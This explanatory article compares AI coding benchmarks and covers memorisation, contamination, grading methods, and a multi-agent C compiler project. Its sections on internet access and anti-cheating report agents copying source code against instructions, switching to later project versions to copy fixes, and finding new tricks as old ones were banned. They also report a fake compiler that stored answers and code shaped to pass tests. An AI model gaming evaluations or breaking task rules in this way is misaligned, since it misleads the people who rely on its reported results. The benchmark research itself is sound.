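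Ding and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on E2E-SWE, where models build a project from a written specification without internet access. They divided each model's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated how many of those runs also occur in the original project:

containment = matching runs ÷ all runs in the model's code

A value of 60% means six in ten of the model's 12-token sequences also appear in the original. A single match could be a coincidence or a standard phrase, but a high value across a whole project is hard to explain unless the model memorised some of the original code.

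| Model | Highest containment | Projects above 50%, out of 186 | Projects above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

Some recent models can write out large parts of a real project from memory. Opus 4.6 never did so in this experiment, which makes it less likely that ProgramBench's language rule lowered its score by preventing it from reproducing memorised source code. This isn't conclusive, because the experiment and ProgramBench used different projects.

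Copying seems to have helped less than one might expect. Ding and colleagues found that the success rate on projects above 50% containment, compared with the rest, was 0.6 percentage points lower for Fable 5, 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8 and 9.6 points higher for Opus 5. With only 24 to 30 heavily copied projects per model, the margin of error on each difference is about 20 points, so the benefit could be zero or large. The copied projects might also have been harder than the others.

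SRE Bench uses programs that its makers have never published, so that models can't rebuild them from source code seen in training. MirrorCode keeps three of its 25 programs out of its public release, which prevents developers from training on those tasks. This protection is weaker, because a model may still have seen the programs' source code if it is public.

### When agents could use the internet

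Even if an agent doesn't remember a program's source code, it can look it up if it has an internet connection. To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues ran four models on ProgramBench with unrestricted internet access, but told them not to look for the source code or wrap the original executable.

Nine language-model judges then read the record of each run. They were three copies each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a mixture meant to reduce the bias of any one model. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation. This happened on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations.

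Some agents copied the project from GitHub. Others installed it through a package manager, a tool for downloading software, and read the source files it stored. As the designers banned particular tricks, more capable models found others.

The exact rates are uncertain, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for those three models. Their overall agreement was a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They disagreed most about Opus 4.6, whose methods tended to be subtler.

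Much of the judges' disagreement was about what counts as cheating. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of several libraries that handlr uses. Five of the nine judges called this a violation, so the run was flagged. The other four thought it was fair because the libraries were not part of handlr itself. On another task, the same model read public documentation for the project's code. Only four judges objected, so that run was not flagged.

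Programmers regularly use the internet, so some people asked why ProgramBench should forbid it. In the Snorkel AI interview, John Yang agreed that access would help with finding related code or reading a language's specification, but he wanted any improvement in scores to be beyond doubt, with "no asterisks". The judges disagreed too often to provide that certainty, so the designers blocked internet access in the real benchmark.

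### Making cheating useless

Both benchmarks now rely mainly on making cheating impossible or useless, rather than detecting it afterwards. Both block internet access and stop the agent from reading the executable. They also grade the agent's code in an environment without the original program, so code that merely calls that program fails.

ProgramBench also removes the project's version history, because agents could copy solutions from it. On SWE-bench, some agents switched to a later version of the project, in which its developers had already fixed the bug, and submitted that fix as their own. The maintainers closed this loophole in October 2025. Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the solutions in each of the 20 most recent submissions had used it.

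MirrorCode uses hidden tests to guard against programs that store answers, as the fake compiler that Codex wrote for SpecBench did. It also scores each program outside the agent's working environment, by comparing the program's recorded output with the original's, so the agent cannot tamper with the result.

Epoch AI tested these measures by telling agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. This is better evidence that the measures work than a list of precautions would be, though a more capable model might find a way to cheat that these agents missed.

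Public records of runs also let outsiders look for tricks that the designers did not foresee. SWE-bench's organisers began to require these records from everyone who submits results, and John Yang said ProgramBench would do the same. None of these measures can remove what a model has already memorised.

### Thin documentation and the authors' audit

The main complaint about ProgramBench's fairness is that some programs, such as FFmpeg, come with far too little documentation. However, an audit by Yang and colleagues found no tests of undocumented options or subcommands. They also argue that well-maintained programs describe their interfaces thoroughly, and that an important feature that can't be discovered would count as a defect.

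The complaint and the audit can both be right, because the audit checked whether the agent could learn that each option exists, while the critics care more about whether it can learn what each option does. FFmpeg's built-in list of options is enough to pass the audit, but the agent still has to find nearly all the detail by probing.

The audit also seems to have missed the tests of two undocumented subcommands in seqtk. Yang and colleagues accept that such tests would be unfair and would encourage models to try inputs at random instead of investigating systematically.

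One of the FFmpeg tests that Yang and colleagues published shows what the agent has to find out. The test first has FFmpeg generate a twentieth of a second of silence, using the expression `anullsrc=r=8000:cl=mono`. `anullsrc` is a built-in source of silence, `r` is the number of sound samples per second, and `mono` means a single channel. FFmpeg can list its built-in sources and describe their settings, so an agent could learn this by running the right help commands. But it would have to look up this one feature among hundreds, while a model that remembers FFmpeg from training may already know the expression.

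Once a rebuild accepts the command, its output must begin with the letters RIFF, which mark this type of audio file. A second command then feeds the file back in, and the rebuild must return it unchanged. A program could pass by printing "RIFF" followed by nonsense, then copying its input to its output. The test therefore requires obscure knowledge of FFmpeg's interface but hardly any ability to process sound.

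### Discoverable in principle

An agent could discover each tested behaviour by running the same command as the test, but it may not find that command in the time available.

If a program has 30 options that can each be on or off, testing each option alone takes 30 runs and testing every pair takes 435. Testing all 2³⁰ combinations (about 1.07 billion) at 100 runs a second would take 124 days, far longer than the six hours a ProgramBench agent has.

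Most options do not affect one another, so a sensible agent would try only a few combinations. It must guess which options interact, without the source code that guided the test writer. A test for an unusual combination is fair if something in the documentation or the program's output would prompt a careful engineer to try it. Without such a clue, an agent would find the combination mostly by luck.

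John Yang described ProgramBench to Snorkel AI as a benchmark that "tests curiosity", because engineering skill doesn't matter if a model hasn't probed the program enough. This is a reasonable aim, but thin documentation makes it harder to achieve, because the less the documentation explains, the more a model gains from remembering the online manual. A high score could therefore reflect either curiosity or memory.

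ProgramBench may also be unfair as a comparison between models. In the first paper, each model had only one attempt per task, but a model's results can vary widely between attempts. In the DeepSeek experiment, the model's five attempts at bedtools2, a toolkit for genetic data, passed 24%, 16%, 19%, 0% and 23% of the tests. On Doxygen, its results ranged from 0% to 34%. The zeros came from code that did not compile. Claude Opus 4.7's single attempt at bedtools2 passed 2%, which might have been a bad run. This variation partly averages out over 200 tasks, but it makes results on individual programs unreliable.

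The programmer behind that experiment also wondered whether Anthropic's models had an advantage because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests. Claude models took the first three places in the original results, but any advantage was not decisive, because GPT-5.5 overtook them within days.

### ProgramBench Vetted

Vetto, a company that sells evaluation work, responded to problems like these with ProgramBench Vetted, a set of 50 tasks. It tests models on them with ProgramBench's default scaffold. Vetto says it wanted to make the score a better measure of the intended behaviour, not just to make the tasks harder. In particular, a model should not earn most of its points by reproducing a shallow interface, as critics say happened with cmatrix.

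Researchers choose the programs, and five leading models write the tests for each one in up to 15 separate attempts. Using several models should reduce any advantage for models related to the test writer, and one model may cover cases that another missed. Vetto then removes tests that repeat one another, so that a single behaviour does not count many times.

Other models act as judges, looking for weak tests, faulty builds and leftover clues about the source code. When a judge finds a problem that seems fixable, a repair model makes a limited change and the task goes back to the judge. Other agents try to cheat. People take over when repeated repairs fail, and they make the final decision on each task.

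These changes address weaknesses, but the process depends heavily on model judges, and ProgramBench's internet trial showed that such judges can disagree often. Human review should help with ambiguous cases.

Vetto reports each model's average reward and the share of tasks that the model resolves or almost resolves. These results cannot show that the new tasks are fairer than the original ones, because the two sets use different programs. To show that, Vetto would have to repair some of the original tasks and check which failures disappeared.

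Vetto's programs are also public, so models may have trained on their source code. The company argues that this matters less than it seems, because a model trained on a program's code may still be unable to retrieve it from the program's behaviour alone. Vetto calls this a "memorization paradox" and compares it to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. For example, a model might be able to name someone's mother but be unable to name the child when given the mother's name.

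The argument fits the MirrorCode programs that models failed to rebuild despite signs of memorization. But a model that can identify a program from its help text does not have to work backwards from behaviour to code. It can go from the name to the code, which is probably the direction in which it learned them. Claude Opus 4.5 identified programs from their help text in ProgramBench's early trials. The paradox is therefore more reassuring for obscure programs than for famous ones such as FFmpeg.

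## Evidence from large projects and from code review

A program can behave exactly like the original and still be slow, or badly organised and hard to maintain. Programmers also have to work out what a customer meant, fit their changes into other people's code, and notice related bugs that nobody reported. Behavioural tests measure little of this. Some evidence comes from close examination of large projects, and more from benchmarks that apply a reviewer's or a client's standards.

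### A C compiler written by 16 agents

In early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini describes the project first-hand in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic. Zhao and colleagues later found that the compiler accepts many invalid programs.

The written specification was short. Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, built from scratch with no outside libraries, that was compatible with GCC, could produce code for several kinds of processor, and could compile the Linux kernel. He specified a few design points but not how to implement them. The agents had no internet access, so they had to work out the rest from test suites, real programs that the compiler had to build, and what the model already knew about C.

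Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a job by writing a small text file, so that the others would choose different jobs, and merged its changes when it finished. A new session then started, with no memory of earlier sessions except the notes they had left. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because a flawed test would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem.

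This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel is one large job, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. If one file in 4,096 caused the failure, halving the candidates each time would find it in 12 builds. This let different agents work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

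GCC served as a reference program here, but the agents did not have to match its machine code, because two compilers can translate the same C program differently and both be correct. This gave the agents far more freedom than they would have in a rebuilding task.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as FFmpeg, SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PC processors, because its own code for that stage takes up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations but only partly succeeded, and new features and fixes frequently broke what already worked.

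Carlini calls the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, read through the project's history and came to a similar view. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) describes the compiler as a "competent textbook implementation", with a coherent structure and surprisingly good design documents. But several choices looked to Lattner like ways to pass the tests rather than general solutions. He therefore expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and thought its reported bugs supported this.

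Carlini also calls the project a clean-room implementation, because the agents had no internet access. It would not have met Compaq's standard, which required a programmer who had never seen the original code. Lattner thinks the model had clearly trained on GCC and LLVM, the compiler project that Clang belongs to, and had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Lattner does not object, having learned from GCC in the same way. But this training makes the compiler weaker evidence of what a model could do with a kind of program that textbooks don't cover.

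### What a single project can show

One success shows that the task is possible, but not how often it could be repeated. The project was also not chosen at random, since Carlini had given the same task to each earlier model in the Claude 4 series, and the tests and scaffold improved along the way. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program. It is unclear how much of the later success came from the newer model and how much from the 16 agents or the better tests.

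A case study is more useful for showing where progress stopped and what allowed it to resume. The agents got stuck on the kernel and made progress again once they could use GCC to divide the work. This is fairly good evidence about the role of the check, since it compares the same project before and after the change.

Another researcher described two large software projects in spring 2026, also with agents working almost alone. The researcher estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful human work. In some respects, one program came close to or beat a large commercial product, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive, but it was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type, and the code was poor.

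The researcher spent an hour or two writing guidance, then had to remind the agents to keep going and to tidy up because, like ProgramBench's agents, they tended to consider themselves finished too early. The researcher did not name the programs, so nobody else can check the estimate, but the mix of strengths and weaknesses is much like that of Carlini's compiler.

### Why a cheap, exact check helps so much

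The researcher argued from this experience that models are unusually good at large programming tasks whose results are quick and easy to check. The agent can write or receive a set of tests, then keep working on whatever still fails. It will make bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting damage. Such tasks also suit training, because a developer can reward correct results automatically.

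A simple calculation shows how much the check matters. Suppose a project has 200 steps, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Without a check, the chance that all 200 are right is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

If a test catches every mistake and the agent gets one more independent try at each failed step, the chance of error per step drops from 2% to 0.04%, and the chance of a perfect result rises to about 92%. But if the test misses one mistake in ten, the chance of a perfect result is only about two in three, however many times the agent retries.

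The researcher estimated the size of the advantage using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2026 the researcher guessed that the horizon was between a month and several years for checkable programming tasks that need no new ideas, around 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks. Both figures are one person's judgements rather than measurements.

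The author accepts that the argument applies less to software that is hard to build piece by piece, such as programs that run on many machines at once, and that it fails when the work needs good ideas. The researcher had much the same system try to improve an AI method that experts had already tuned well, and it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It struggled to find promising ideas and lost time waiting for experiments.

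One reply's author accepted the results but disputed what they show about the models, and asked readers to imagine an unlimited supply of people who each join a project for only a few days and know little about it. Given a reference program and a set of tests, each person could pick a failing test, run the reference program to see the right behaviour, write the missing code, and check that nothing else had broken. Such a team might finish a rebuild that would take one person many months. On this view, the models' success shows that the job divides into small pieces, and the relevant task length may be a few days or a week.

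The person who replied also predicted that the team's code would be hard to maintain and would have many mistakes wherever the tests did not cover it. They thought that AI rebuilds were already failing in roughly this way.

The researcher largely agreed and thought a horizon of a few days was plausible under that definition. But the researcher argued that a model that works this way could still have large effects, because so much useful work can be divided. Models may also be better than people at picking up a half-finished project from written notes.

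The C compiler fits the reply well. Some 2,000 sessions wrote it, each starting with no memory, and progress stopped when the job could no longer be split. Lattner's review also supports the prediction about untested behaviour. The first major version of the code fits the reply less well, because it laid out the compiler's basic architecture in a single step. A newcomer with one failing test would not do that much, although the architecture was a standard one.

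Among rebuilding tasks, MirrorCode gives agents visible tests to check their work against, while ProgramBench's agents have to devise their own. High scores on MirrorCode are therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on work without existing tests.

### How models lay out a rebuilt program

ProgramBench lets models organise their code as they like, so its results also show how they choose to organise it. Yang and colleagues compared rebuilds with the original source code, using only the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median rebuild had 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the original. In two-thirds of the runs, the rebuild's folders were also nested less deeply.

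The models wrote far fewer functions, and made them longer:

| Model | Functions, original | Functions, rebuild | Average lines per function, original | Average lines per function, rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The function counts are medians. The figures for the originals differ because each model did well on a different set of programs.

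Some of the difference in length comes from missing features, since these rebuilds could fail up to a quarter of the tests. The tests also don't use about a fifth of the original lines. But even if the rebuilds lacked a proportional number of lines for both reasons, they would be about 60% as long as the originals, and they were only 38% as long. Part of the remaining difference is probably due to language, since models often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C.

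Yang and colleagues see the results as a sign of weak design. Programmers divide code into files and short functions so that they can understand or replace one part without reading everything else. A program with nine functions has few parts that they can treat separately. The models also rarely revised the layout of their code. In the median Opus 4.7 run, a single edit produced 67% of the final code.

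The models' style has a reasonable defence. Most of the original projects had many contributors, and separate files help people avoid getting in each other's way. An agent writing 1,200 lines alone in one afternoon doesn't have that problem, and it can reread the whole program quickly. Extra structure would be wasted if nobody changed the code again.

The defence is convincing for a small tool, and the difference between functions of 29 lines and 25 is minor. It gets weaker as programs grow. In Carlini's compiler, changes in one place kept breaking another, even though one agent had the job of improving the design and another of removing duplicate code. Counting files and functions cannot show whether the defence holds, because a poor design causes problems only when someone tries to change the program, and ProgramBench ends before that happens.

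Its tests do not measure speed or memory use either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuild could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

FrontierCode is meant to measure what behavioural tests leave out. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The model has to change existing code, and is judged on whether the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, would merge the result. The maintainers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

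Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example in which two versions of the code behave identically but only one is acceptable. The task was to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted code along these lines:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
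```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something more like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place because the helper currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream, so no behavioural test of the current program could distinguish them. But if someone later changes the helper to write to a file, the second version will split each warning in two.

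Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. They cover correctness, and sometimes speed or changes to unrelated files. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, including those for style. The benchmark also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed does not test the fix.

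No maintainer looks at the models' answers. Tests check what they can, and a language model applies the criteria for code quality, so the score is a prediction of a maintainer's verdict. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the score, and probably higher, because an acceptable change can lose marks for style.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), introduced in October, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and it has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

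*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in November, at 49.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, although Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. Raising Fable 5.2 from the second-highest effort setting to the maximum increased the average cost to $44.70 per task and lowered the score. This is roughly what one would expect from the argument about easy checks, since an agent without the marking criteria cannot tell whether more work is improving its answer. The drop could also be noise, since it comes from a single comparison.

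Cognition sells its own coding model, SWE-2, and includes it in the rankings. There is no obvious sign of favouritism. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, and Kimi K3, which Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount.

SWE-2 seems to fall behind GPT-6 Astra on harder tasks, whether tests or reviewers' criteria set the standard. On DeepSWE, which grades with tests, SWE-2 scored 73.0% against Astra's 74.1%, as Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports. On FrontierCode 2.0, which includes maintainers' criteria, it scored little more than half as much as Astra. The type of grading doesn't seem to explain the difference. The two models were close on FrontierCode 1.1, which already included the maintainers' criteria, and SWE-2 was even further behind on Terminal-Bench 4, where automatic checks grade the work against detailed instructions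 (27.3% against 57.9%).

### Freelance projects and private company code

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a model's work would satisfy a paying client. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI created it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues presented it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered. The main score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

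The best score on the index was 2.5% at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, nearly twice the score of Opus 4.8. Better scaffolds account for some of the rise. The index covers many kinds of remote work besides programming, so it shows that models are getting better at satisfying clients in general, but is weaker evidence about the quality of their code.

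Real-SWE tests programming on code that models are unlikely to have seen. The company Specific Labs made its ten tasks from private code licensed from businesses, including an events app with more than 200,000 users. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes one task in which a billing service has been sending invoices without tax. Some of the service's business customers set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain buyers are exempt whatever the business's settings. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still issue the invoice.

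Real-SWE's instructions describe the intended result and leave the agent to find the details in the code and connected services. Specific Labs requires that anything its checks depend on be stated or reasonably discoverable, which is close to ProgramBench's rule. Because the checks are automatic, Real-SWE tests whether a model can follow a company's rules rather than whether the company's engineers would like the code.

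| Test | Made by | What it samples | How it grades | Leading score, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Changes to open-source projects | Tests and maintainers' criteria | 49.1% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 freelance projects | Human evaluators | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Specific Labs | Ten changes to private company code | Automatic checks | 38.8% (Fable 5.1, September 2026) |

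All three scores are more than double the 7% of ProgramBench tasks that Fable 5.1 appears to have resolved. ProgramBench requires hundreds of tests to pass at once, and its tasks are whole programs rather than changes to existing ones, so the gap does not show that people are easier to satisfy than tests.

Rankings are easier to compare across benchmarks than percentages. Fable 5.1 ranked near the top on both ProgramBench and Real-SWE. GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent. It solved more of SRE Bench's binary-analysis tasks than Fable 5.1 did, but came last of eight models on Real-SWE, with 16.2%. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, each attempted eight times by every model, so two or three tasks that happened to suit one model could account for much of the gap on that benchmark.
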